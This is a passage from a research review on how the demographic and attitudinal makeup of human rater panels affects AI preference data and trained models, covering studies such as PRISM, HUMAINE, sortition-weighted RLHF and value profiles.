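Orlikowski and colleagues found almost no benefit for new raters, while Cai and Zafarani found a small one under favourable conditions. The difference could come from the focus on hate speech, a much larger pool of raters or a different scoring method, but nobody has yet varied these one at a time. There is also no agreed explanation for why identifying numbers helped so much in one experiment but worsened results in Fleisig's.

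The studies also differ on which traits matter. Age made a clear difference in POPQUORN, no clear difference in DICES, and almost none in DIVE. Women and men differed slightly in DIVE but not in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. No single list of traits suits every task, as Mansbridge's test for choosing groups implies.

### Language models in place of raters

Because human ratings are expensive, some researchers ask language models to imitate raters. They might tell a model to answer as a Black woman in her twenties and then ask it how harmful an image is. The model receives much the same information that a developer uses to fill a quota.

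Models predict individuals' ratings poorly from demographic profiles. Cai and Zafarani added profiles to the instructions of three models on two datasets, and accuracy, measured by AUC, fell in five of the six comparisons. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that giving a model more attributes can reduce its agreement with human raters. Wang and colleagues tried explicit reasoning about how a person's background might affect their view, but it did little to improve predictions of individual ratings.

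The models do better at estimating averages, but not only because they have learned something about each group. Without profiles, Wang and colleagues' models predicted that raters would almost all agree that 37% of the texts were inoffensive, when raters agreed this closely on only 17%. With profiles, the models predicted such agreement for about 26%. Mentioning a particular person seems to have made the models less likely to predict that everyone would agree, which would improve their estimates whichever group that person belonged to.

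Rastogi and colleagues' results may have a similar explanation. They asked a small model to rate the DIVE images, and adding demographic profiles raised the correlation with human ratings from about 0.02 to 0.23. But the increase was similar for every group, and they did not report a test with the wrong profiles, which would show whether the model had used the profiles' content or had started to rate more like people in general.

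Models sometimes identify a specific group difference. Japanese raters in Wang and colleagues' data were less likely than average to call texts offensive, but a model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would be offended by one post about a historically sensitive topic that did not offend most people. Such successes were rare. When the researchers tested whether models could predict which texts a group would judge unusually, the best method beat chance by less than four percentage points.

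The models' judgments are also closer to those of some groups than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) identifies the quarter of human raters whose judgments are closest to a model's and calculates what share of each demographic group falls in that quarter. On three datasets, the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On a fourth, the pattern varied from model to model. A developer who replaced human raters with these models would therefore risk misrepresenting young men from sub-Saharan Africa the most.

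Giving a model a profile may not fix this, and it can also hide disagreement within a group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research showing that models often give nearly the same answer every time they imitate a group. A model imitating the 17 white women in their fifties with college degrees could give nearly the same answer 17 times, even where the women disagreed.

The models in these experiments were mostly small, and stronger ones may estimate group averages better. But even a stronger model could not distinguish those 17 women by their profiles, which are identical. To predict each woman's judgments, a model would need other information about her, such as what she values or how she rated other texts.

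## What balanced panels change in preference data and trained models

Most of the studies described so far asked people to rate texts for offensiveness, politeness or safety. To test whether a panel's makeup also affects preference data and the models trained on it, researchers need datasets that record each rater's demographics, and few public ones do.

### Different raters, different favourites

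PRISM made such tests possible. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. The researchers then asked them for six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, from a set of 21, answered each opening message. The rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with their favourite. This produced 8,011 conversations. For Britain and the United States, the researchers also recruited samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender.

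The ranking of the 21 models depended on who did the rating. Relative to the overall ranking, one model fell four places among Americans, another fell seven among people in Asia, and a third rose seven among people in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also gave noisy rankings, so chance may explain part of these shifts. Raters wrote their own prompts, so two groups may have preferred different models partly because they asked about different things.

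Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a panel choose one model for everybody. They drew panels at random, identified each panel's favourite model, and calculated how highly other people had rated it. Larger panels tended to choose models that other people rated more highly. In the American data, panels of 100 men chose less well for the population than panels of 100 people drawn from the representative sample. But panels of 100 white raters appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than the representative panels, while leaving non-white people worse off. One possible reason is that an all-white panel picks the majority's favourite more reliably because it leaves the minority out. The case for including minorities in proportion may therefore rest on fairness to them, even where it does not raise average satisfaction.

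No panel could have picked a model that most people preferred, because Americans gave even the most popular model the top score only 45% of the time when they saw it next to up to three others.

A much larger project, HUMAINE, measured which traits matter most. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, where the researchers work. They set targets for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers compared 28 models and weighted the results to census figures. Their statistical model estimated separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, to avoid counting a difference due to party as an effect of age.

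Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. A developer with a mostly young rater pool could therefore choose a model that older people like much less, and an age quota would help prevent this.

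Age also mattered more than politics, although party predicts votes far better than age does. The subjects of the conversations may explain this. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and the most common topics included health, sport and cooking. Preferences between answers to such requests may depend more on length and tone than on values. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart statistically.

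When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they asked for the overall winner. They suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal these qualities. They did not test gender or education. The differences between groups' rankings also do not measure how much people of the same age disagreed.

### When the answers are too alike

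Raters can express a value only if the answers they are shown differ on it. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a loved one has died. Some people would want an answer that draws on faith, and others a secular one. If a religious rater is shown four answers and all are secular, the rater still has to pick one, and the developer learns nothing about the rater's religion.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this happens often. They first surveyed 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, with four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a model made by Meta, where most of the researchers work. The researchers chose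 the other three to differ in values. Most varied on one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey: traditional against secular values, or concern with security ("survival") against concern with self-expression.

People's choices varied widely within each country but little between the five countries. On these everyday requests, quotas by nationality would have done little to balance a panel's values. Twenty-one models also answered the same requests in English. Nearly all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

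The survey probably overstates how much people disagree. The main analysis excludes Llama's default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time. An American's score on each scale therefore rests on only about three choices, so few that someone choosing at random would often get a lopsided score. The 61% also suggests that many people are content with the default answers, whatever values those answers reflect.

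The training experiment is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's opening prompts and replaced the human raters with an AI judge that always favoured the answer closer to a given value. They trained models on the judge's choices, then measured how often each trained model expressed that value more strongly than the original model. A score of 50% means no change. For comparison, they repeated the training with new candidate answers, generated by asking one model for four responses reflecting diverse values. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with direct preference optimization.

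| Value the judge always favoured | Trained on PRISM's own answers | Trained on varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 62% | 81% |

The judge acted like a panel whose members all hold the same value and always apply it. It still shifted the model only slightly when it had to choose among PRISM's answers. No real panel is that one-sided, so replacing one mixed group of people with another should have a smaller effect on these values.

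The same researchers then used varied answers to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, with at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. They tried to match the raters to each country's AI users on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but could not, even when paying $28 to $90 an hour. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men. All raters had to know some English, which made it harder to find people with less education.

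After a second round of recruitment, a selection algorithm like those used for citizens' assemblies produced subsets totalling 2,215 people. The subsets are roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating them as fully representative. The older raters who persisted through the video calls may also differ from those who gave up.

### Training on one group's feedback

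Researchers can test whether a panel's makeup affects a trained model by training two copies of the model on feedback from different groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, with 1,095 American and German raters who judged answers to prompts about gender. They trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black raters. They repeated this with seven language models and used another model to score the results.

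Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. In a separate test, training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training. Replacing every man with a woman thus changed toxicity about a seventh as much as training did. A quota that raised women's share from 40% to 50% would presumably have a much smaller effect.

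Members of the same group often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement mattered more than whose feedback they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while taking a majority vote reduced it by only 0.158. Averaging the ratings for each answer worked almost as well as keeping them all, at 0.229, so the extra training examples from keeping every rating are unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

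Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested a more extreme contrast by training two copies of a model on the same questions and candidate answers and changing only the simulated raters. One copy's raters were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were the reverse. They based the simulated choices on real survey responses. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties' supporters differ widely. The copies chose different answers to between 12% and 41% of these questions, depending on the type of model. In all five runs for each type, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

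Two copies can also differ by chance, and Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train pairs on the same mix of raters to measure how much. A smaller test gives a rough idea. Two copies of a small model disagreed on 31.9% of questions when they learned from completely separate feedback, and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population's answers. The researchers ran each version only once.

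The raters' politics clearly affected these models, but the conditions favoured a large effect. Party is an attitude closely tied to the questions, and the candidate answers took recognisably different positions. Demographic quotas control traits that are more weakly related to opinion, and raters on panels with these quotas often choose among similar answers.

### Training on a 145-person panel

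*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) is the most direct test of demographic quotas in training. The researchers started with the 1,394 PRISM raters who had given usable preferences, and set marginal quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each quota allowed a deviation of a tenth of its target, so a category with a 50% target could make up 45% to 55% of the panel. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

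The researchers used leximin, the lottery that makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, to calculate each rater's chance of joining the panel. They then trained models in two ways. The "hard panel" method draws one panel and uses only its members' preferences. The "soft panel" method uses every rater's preferences, weighted by that rater's chance of selection.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when a model favours answers that the rater rejected. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the average loss over rater i's comparisons, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Averaging within each rater first means that someone who made 200 comparisons counts no more than someone who made 20. For a panel S with k members, the hard panel's objective is the average over those members:

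L_hard(θ | S) = (1/k) × Σ Lᵢ(θ), summed over the raters in S

If πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection, the soft panel's objective is:

L_soft(θ) = (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ(θ), summed over all raters

The chances add up to k, because every panel has k members. The two objectives are linked by an identity:

E[L_hard(θ | S)] = L_soft(θ)

The left-hand side is the hard panel's loss averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. Rater i has probability πᵢ of being on the panel and counts for 1/k when on it, so i's average weight is πᵢ/k, the same as in the soft panel. In the earlier example of six volunteers for a panel of two, Tom had a 75% chance of a seat and the others had 25% each. Tom would count for 37.5% of the soft panel's loss and the others for 12.5% each.

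The identity holds for the average over all possible panels, but a model trained on a single panel can differ considerably from the soft panel's model, just as a single sample can differ from the population.

Sana and colleagues began with versions of Llama that had not been trained for conversation. They compared five models: one with no further training, one trained on the full pool, one trained on 230 raters from PRISM's own representative American sample, and the hard and soft panel models. They judged the models against 75 principles that a panel of Americans had helped to write. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the five models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions five times.

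| Comparison, 8-billion-parameter models | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard panel against full pool | 61.8% | 60.2% to 63.4% |
| Hard panel against PRISM's US sample | 57.6% | 56.1% to 59.2% |
| Soft panel against full pool | 52.0% | 50.6% to 53.4% |

The five models ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the test with two smaller versions of Llama. The researchers conclude that representative feedback moves a model towards the values of a representative public.

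### Other explanations for the wins

The soft panel has the same demographic target as the hard panel and ten times as much data, but it barely beat the full pool. If demographic balance had produced the hard panel's 61.8%, the soft panel should have come close to it. Most of the hard panel's lead probably comes from something else, such as the particular people the lottery drew or the effects of training on a small dataset.

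All the models received the same number of updates, so those trained on smaller datasets went through their data many more times. The repetition counts in the table follow from the published dataset sizes.

| Final rank | Model | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 |
| 2 | PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 |
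| 3 | Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | about 2 |
| 4 | Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |

The more often training repeated the data, the higher the model ranked. Sana and colleagues noticed that the two models trained on less data had changed more, so they retrained both with fewer updates to make all the models change by about the same amount. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little. But training still used each comparison about 12 times for the hard panel's model and about 7 times for the US sample's model.

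None of the five models was trained on an equally small panel drawn without quotas, which would have been the natural control. If a model trained on 145 randomly chosen raters had also beaten the full-pool model about 60% of the time, the quotas would explain little of the improvement. PRISM's American sample can't replace this control, because it is larger and the PRISM team also matched it to the population.

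The soft panel's small two-point advantage is also ambiguous. Every comparison counted equally in the full pool's model, so raters who made more comparisons had more influence. The soft panel gave each rater's comparisons the same total weight before applying the demographic weights. Equalising the raters could have produced the advantage even without the demographic weights.

The researchers also drew only one panel. Their intervals show how much the results would vary if the judge's rankings were different, but not if the panel were made up of 145 different people. A new panel would change the prompts as well as the preferences, because PRISM's raters chose their own topics.

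Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, while 27 were in Britain and 62 were elsewhere. A married Catholic graduate in Mexico can count toward the same quotas as one in Ohio. Yet this panel beat a sample recruited to represent Americans, which would be surprising if the test measured how well a model reflects American values.

### The public constitution as a yardstick

The 75 principles come from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but not race, because their recruitment company's tools did not cover it. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and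 voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes.

The researchers used the votes to divide participants into two groups with similar opinions. For each proposal, they multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They kept proposals that scored at least about 0.723. If 85% of each group agreed with a proposal, it scored 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and just missed the cut. This rule protects each group from having the other's views imposed on it, but it also removes nearly everything the groups disagreed about.

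Under the surviving principles, answers should be unbiased, easy to understand, respectful and friendly. A model can do well on them by being better at conversation, and models that start with no conversational training have plenty of room to improve. The test therefore gives little information about whether a model reflects what older Americans, Catholics or people without degrees think about a disputed question.

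Training a model on the public's principles can even make its opinions less like the public's. When Huang and colleagues did this, their model's answers to opinion polls matched those of every political group slightly less well than the answers of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. The researchers think this is because their model declined to give an opinion more often. Many people may want a chatbot to do that, but then matching public opinion and following the public's rules are different goals, and a developer has to choose between them.

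The measure also assumes part of what the experiment was meant to test. People were selected by demographic traits and their votes were treated as the public's, without a check on whether those selected from each group held views typical of that group.

Using an AI judge adds further uncertainty. GPT-5.2's repeated rankings were mostly consistent, but Sana and colleagues did not ask any people to judge the answers, so it is unclear whether Americans would agree with them. Longer answers won 53.7% of comparisons, though Sana and colleagues reasonably argue that this preference for length is too weak to explain the main ranking. They also describe quotas as "imperfect proxies for values", but their experiment does not measure how imperfect they are.

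### Measuring values within groups

None of these studies measured whether a balanced panel's members from each group had the same spread of values as that group in the population. Sana and colleagues checked how many older people and graduates were on their panel, but not whether those people were typical of their groups.

To measure this, researchers could write prompts on disputed subjects, with candidate answers that clearly differ in values, and ask a large random sample of the public to choose between the answers. They would then draw many panels of equal size from one pool of volunteers, half with quotas and half without, and give every panel the same prompts and answers. Comparing the results would show whether, for example, the over-55s on the quota panels make the same choices as over-55s in the public.

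A single panel would be too small for this comparison. A group that makes up a tenth of a 145-person panel has about 14 members, so its estimate would have a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points. Combining panels would help, but the total number of volunteers from each group would still limit precision.

In the last stage, the researchers would train one model on each panel's choices, using the same number of comparisons and updates for each. Members of the public who had not taken part would then choose among the models' answers to new prompts. Differences among the models trained on unrestricted panels would show how much results vary by chance. Quotas would have helped if the models trained on quota panels came closer to the public's choices than those trained on unrestricted panels, by more than this chance variation.

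The researchers would need to report the panels' choices separately from the models' behaviour, because training can hide a panel's disagreement. If 60% of a panel prefers one answer, a model trained to favour the more popular answer may give it almost every time. Even a model that gave each answer as often as the public does could combine answers in ways few people would, such as taking a strictly religious view of marriage and a secular view of funerals. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating models that imitate demographic groups, which covers more than their answers to individual questions.

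## Choosing raters by their attitudes

Attitude-based sampling means choosing or weighting raters by what they believe. An organiser could use it if they fear that the graduates or the over-55s on a panel are untypical of their groups. It follows the "politics of ideas", which Phillips contrasts with the politics of presence. Some political theorists would go further and give seats in an assembly to ways of thinking instead of to people.

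### Seats for ways of thinking

The singer Bono once said that he represented many people in Africa who had never asked him to. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, point out that nobody elected him and that most of those people don't know who he is. They think his claim makes most sense if he represents a discourse, a shared way of understanding an issue that includes assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another. In Bono's discourse, Africans are victims of an unjust world who have a claim on the conscience of the rich but little power of their own. A critic could agree that he represents this discourse and still doubt that it benefits anyone in Africa.

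Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that decisions improve when people criticise a proposal from the angle of every relevant discourse, regardless of how many people hold each one. Matching the public's proportions can do harm, because a group that leans one way at the start tends to lean further that way after talking. An issue also has fewer discourses than a legislature has members, so 15 to 20 people might cover them all. They consider demographic quotas a poor way to do this, because people with different social characteristics may well hold the same discourses.

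Dryzek and Niemeyer also think that individuals are divided. A government employee may prefer one party's platform on moral grounds but vote for its rival because she fears losing her job to budget cuts. Her vote reflects only that fear, while an assembly that included both discourses would hear both sides of her. Liberals might reply that an autonomous person should settle such conflicts before anyone represents her, but Dryzek and Niemeyer answer that this can force her to suppress part of herself. Rating forms do the same to a rater torn between answers A and B, since she usually has to pick one.

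They suggest choosing representatives with a technique called Q methodology. Researchers collect 35 to 60 statements about an issue, preferably from ordinary political talk. Several hundred randomly selected people then sort the statements from those they most agree with to those they most disagree with. Factor analysis, a statistical method for summarising correlated answers, finds a few typical ways of sorting the statements, and each counts as a discourse. The people whose sorting correlates most strongly with a discourse are its best representatives.

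A study of Russians in the late 1990s found three discourses this way. People who shared the first stayed committed to democracy despite its recent failures, those who shared the second regretted the end of the Soviet Union, and those who shared the third wanted economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The two people who tied for the closest match to the third were a student who called herself a nonpartisan atheist and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics. A quota for occupation would have put them in different categories.

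However, giving each discourse the same number of seats fails to respect people's equal claim to be counted. Suppose that nine tenths of the public think a chatbot may joke about any religion and one tenth think it never should. If each discourse gets one seat, a person in the smaller camp has nine times as much influence as a person in the larger one. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept this because they want the assembly to hear every argument, and they don't claim that representing discourses is always better than representing individuals. But most rating work counts preferences, so Mansbridge's requirement that power match numbers applies. Equal seats would suit a panel that drafts rating instructions or looks for objections to an answer. For preference data, a developer would have to weight each discourse by the number of people who hold it.

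The method also gives a lot of power to whoever runs it. Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that it risks "empowering an unaccountable social scientific elite" and that different methods may find different discourses. They suggest taking the statements from everyday language, asking participants whether a summary of the discourse describes them, and letting the people who match it best choose their own representative. The risk is greater when the method is used to choose raters, because the researchers would work for a company with a stake in the result.

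Khoban (2021), in *Interpretative Interactions*, defends variety of experience for a different reason. Good deliberation requires participants to work out how they would think and feel in someone else's position. Khoban argues, following Jürgen Habermas and Hannah Arendt, that they can do this only by talking to people who are actually in different positions. Participants must also be free to change their views, which is harder for someone who is there to represent a particular interest. Dryzek and Niemeyer do let representatives change their minds, if they can justify the change in terms that make sense within their original discourse. Khoban's argument applies to a panel that meets to write principles for a chatbot, but not to raters who work alone.

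### Beliefs about race and speech

Selecting raters by attitude makes sense only if attitudes predict ratings better than demographic traits do. In an early test, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English without being hostile, and five contained swearing. The raters then answered questions on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for unrestricted speech and traditionalism.

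The table shows roughly how much of the variance in people's average offensiveness rating of the anti-Black posts each characteristic accounts for by itself. The attitude figures are the squares of the published correlations, and the gender and race figures are converted from the published gaps between groups.

| Characteristic | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 20% |
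| Support for unrestricted speech | 16% |
| Political leaning | 14% |
| Gender | 2% |
| Race | 1% |

The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of the participants were Black. White participants also found these posts offensive, rating them 3.59 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.85 among Black participants.

However, the scale for racist beliefs and the ratings of racist posts measure nearly the same thing. The scale covers denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts complained that there is no white history month. Someone who shares that complaint is very unlikely to call it offensive. Participants also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so the rating may have influenced their answers. Sap and colleagues add that some of the attitudes correlate very strongly with demographics, so part of the effect attributed to attitudes in the table may overlap with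 the effect of demographic traits.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts and answered one question about each attitude instead of a full scale. Raters' racist beliefs still had a significant effect on their ratings of anti-Black posts, though a smaller one. Their race and gender had no significant effect.

Conservative participants found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but they rated posts in African American English as more toxic. Conservatives and traditionalists also judged swearing more harshly. A panel that is too conservative could therefore be too lenient on anti-Black posts and too strict on posts that contain African American English or swearing.

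A developer who ignores raters' attitudes may still end up favouring some of them. Sap and colleagues compared the ratings with scores from PerspectiveAPI, a popular automatic toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs.

### Moral outlook across regions

Raters' beliefs about race and speech are useful for choosing who should judge hateful posts, but may not help in choosing who should judge advice on a family quarrel. A broader measure of moral outlook could in principle cover both. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) tested one in *D3CODE*, with the 4,309 raters from 21 countries discussed earlier. After rating comments for offensiveness, the raters completed the MFQ-2, the newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. An algorithm then sorted them into six clusters of people with similar moral scores.

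The researchers compared these clusters with eight world regions on the group association index, which is above 1 when members agree with one another more than with outsiders. One moral cluster scored 1.46, higher than any region, but region was usually the better predictor of which raters would agree. The other five clusters scored between 0.75 and 1.05, while six of the eight regions scored 1.15 or more.

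The clusters may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires. Members of one cluster agreed most with every kind of moral statement, and many came from the Indian, Arab and sub-Saharan African regions. Members of another agreed least with most kinds, and came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Chinese cultural region. This second cluster's index was 0.75, which means its members agreed with outsiders more than with one another. They may have shared a reluctance to endorse strong statements more than a set of values. Davani and colleagues describe the most cohesive cluster's moral scores as high in one passage and low in another, so it is also unclear what united its members.

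Attitudes don't necessarily predict ratings better than demographic traits do. A general moral questionnaire predicted ratings less well than geography did here, while questions closely related to the content being rated predicted them well in the American study.

### Values inferred from past ratings

A developer could infer raters' attitudes from how they rate, instead of deciding in advance which attitudes matter. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of a person's past ratings and asked it to list values or beliefs that might explain them. They call this list a value profile, and its entries include "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Context and intent matter". A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers trained this second model on half of the raters and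 tested it on the rest.

To compare profiles with demographic information, they measured how much each improves predictions. For every rating, the model gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. The usable information in a description of the rater is:

usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

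Usable information is measured in nats. If a model gives the actual answer a probability of 50% without a description and 60% with one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so the description contains 0.18 nats of usable information. The researchers train a separate model for each kind of description so that each model can learn to use its kind.

The table gives their results for three large datasets: an American opinion survey of about 10,000 people, hate-speech ratings by 864 people, and ratings of chatbot conversations by 160 people in the DICES dataset. "Background answers" covers everything the dataset recorded about a person, including party or ideology where available.

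| What the model learns about the rater | Opinion survey | Hate speech | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All background answers | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Best single background answer | 0.091 (ideology) | 0.010 (importance of religion) | 0.002 (country) |
| Value profile | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Background answers and profile | 0.158 | 0.059 | 0.070 |
| One past rating | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
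| Many past ratings (up to 32, or 16 for conversations) | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.105 |

Profiles contained far more usable information about how people rated hate speech and chatbot conversations than their answers to background questions did. Even one past rating helped more than everything the datasets recorded about a person's background. Profiles also kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings they came from.

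On the opinion survey too, profiles did much better than demographic traits in the narrower sense, though slightly worse than the full set of background answers. Those answers included party and ideology, which count as attitudes here, and many of the survey's questions were political. When Sorensen and colleagues separated the background answers, the ones about values, such as party and ideology, contained 0.106 nats of information, and the ones about identity contained only 0.015. Sex, education and income contained 0.002 each.

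Combining background answers with profiles generally worked at least as well as using the better of the two alone. The gain was clear in the opinion survey and in a smaller British one. In the other two datasets in the table, adding background answers to the profile made no real difference.

The test of value profiles that matters most for model training used about 8,000 choices between chatbot answers from PRISM. Profiles seemed to contain about 0.020 nats of information about people's choices, but the results were too noisy to show a clear benefit. Even people's own past choices contained only about 0.009 nats. The case for value profiles is therefore much stronger for opinions and toxicity than for preference data.

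### Why profile clusters beat demographic groups

A developer can't set a quota for thousands of individual profiles, so Sorensen and colleagues also grouped raters. They picked 100 profiles at random and calculated how well each predicted each rater's known ratings. They then searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that best predicted the ratings when each rater was assigned to the most suitable profile in the set. This method doesn't require raters to have judged the same texts.

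For chatbot conversations, grouping people into two clusters gave 0.064 nats of information, compared with 0.002 for grouping them by country. In the opinion survey, four clusters gave 0.109 nats, compared with 0.091 for the best single background answer. For hate speech, four clusters gave 0.029 nats, compared with 0.010 for the best single background answer.

The search chooses clusters because they predict ratings, whereas categories such as sex and country exist for other reasons. The algorithm also assigns people to clusters based on how they have already rated similar texts. For both reasons, the clusters should predict people's ratings better than country does.

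In the opinion survey, the algorithm put almost only conservatives in one cluster and mostly liberals in another, although it had no access to anyone's ideology. For the chatbot conversations, people of each sex, age, race, education level and country were spread almost evenly across the clusters. Those clusters differed mainly in how sensitive people were to toxicity in general, and demographic quotas would have done almost nothing to balance a panel on that sensitivity.

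Value profiles are written from a rater's past ratings, so a developer can't use them to recruit the first raters. The developer could instead recruit a broad pool, give everyone a trial set of texts, and then choose or weight raters by their answers. The trial could be short, because in the opinion survey eight past answers were as useful as a full profile. But the developer would also need to know how common each cluster is in the population, which would require a random sample of the public to rate the trial set as well.

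Asking about ideology is simpler, since an organiser can do it before hiring anyone. The answer gave more than three quarters as much information about survey opinions as a profile did. But political affiliation gave only 0.001 nats of information about hate-speech ratings, so the usual question about politics won't balance a panel for every task.

### Hiring more raters where predictions fail

A developer can also use the ratings it already has to decide whom to recruit next. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) proposes a way to do this when a language model does most of the rating and the budget for human raters is small. The model rates every item, and the developer uses a few randomly chosen human ratings to find the model's errors. A second program learns which kinds of raters the model imitates worst, and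 the developer then collects more ratings from people like them.

This deliberately unbalances the panel, so the method corrects for it afterwards. A rating that had a one in five chance of being collected counts five times as much as one that was certain to be. A developer can therefore recruit extra people with a rare perspective without giving that perspective extra influence. The same correction would let a developer include every discourse, as Dryzek and Niemeyer want, and still count people equally.

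The researchers tested the method on offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN. GPT-5.2 was least accurate for people aged 50 and over, so the method collected about 26 ratings from them on average, compared with 22 under uniform sampling. The typical error for this group fell from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But the average error across all three age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points, because the fixed budget left fewer ratings for the other two groups. The results for politeness were similar, but the error for people aged 50 and over fell more and the average error rose less.

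Mehrotra and colleagues used only demographic groups, but they note that the method could use any characteristic along which perspectives vary. Demographics reveal little about individual ratings, so using attitudes might help the program find where the model fails, though this has yet to be tested.

### An attitude quota in numbers

In the earlier example, a chatbot refuses to joke about a religion. Suppose half the population believes offensive speech does real harm, and 80% of these people approve of the refusal, compared with 20% of everyone else. The population's approval rate is then 50%. Each group's average differs from the population's by 0.3, so the variance between groups is 0.3² = 0.09. That is 36% of the total variance of 0.25, compared with 4% for education.

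This belief could explain why the education quota had so little effect when the non-graduates in the pool were atypical. Suppose two thirds of all graduates hold it but only one third of all non-graduates do. The graduates in the pool are typical, but 58% of its non-graduates hold the belief. Since 80% of the pool are graduates, about 65% of the pool hold it.

| Panel | Share who hold the belief | Estimated approval |
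|---|---|---|
| Pool without quotas | 65% | 59% |
| Half graduates | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Half holders of the belief | 50% | 50% |
| 60% holders, because of a mistaken survey | 60% | 56% |

The education quota replaces graduates with non-graduates who are almost as likely to hold the belief, so it barely changes the result. The attitude quota removes the whole error, but only because in this example the belief accounts for every difference between the pool and the public. If 30% rather than 20% of the volunteers without the belief approved, the panel with the attitude quota would show 55% approval.

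The last row shows the effect of a mistaken benchmark. The survey overstates how common the belief is by 10 percentage points, and the gap between the groups is 60 points, so the error is 0.1 × 60 = 6 points. The same mistake about the share of graduates would produce an error of only 2 points, because the gap between graduates and non-graduates is 20 points. A strong predictor can correct more bias, but errors in its benchmark also distort the result more. Even so, the mistaken quota is better than none, because 60% is closer to the truth than the pool's 65%.

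### Difficulties in practice

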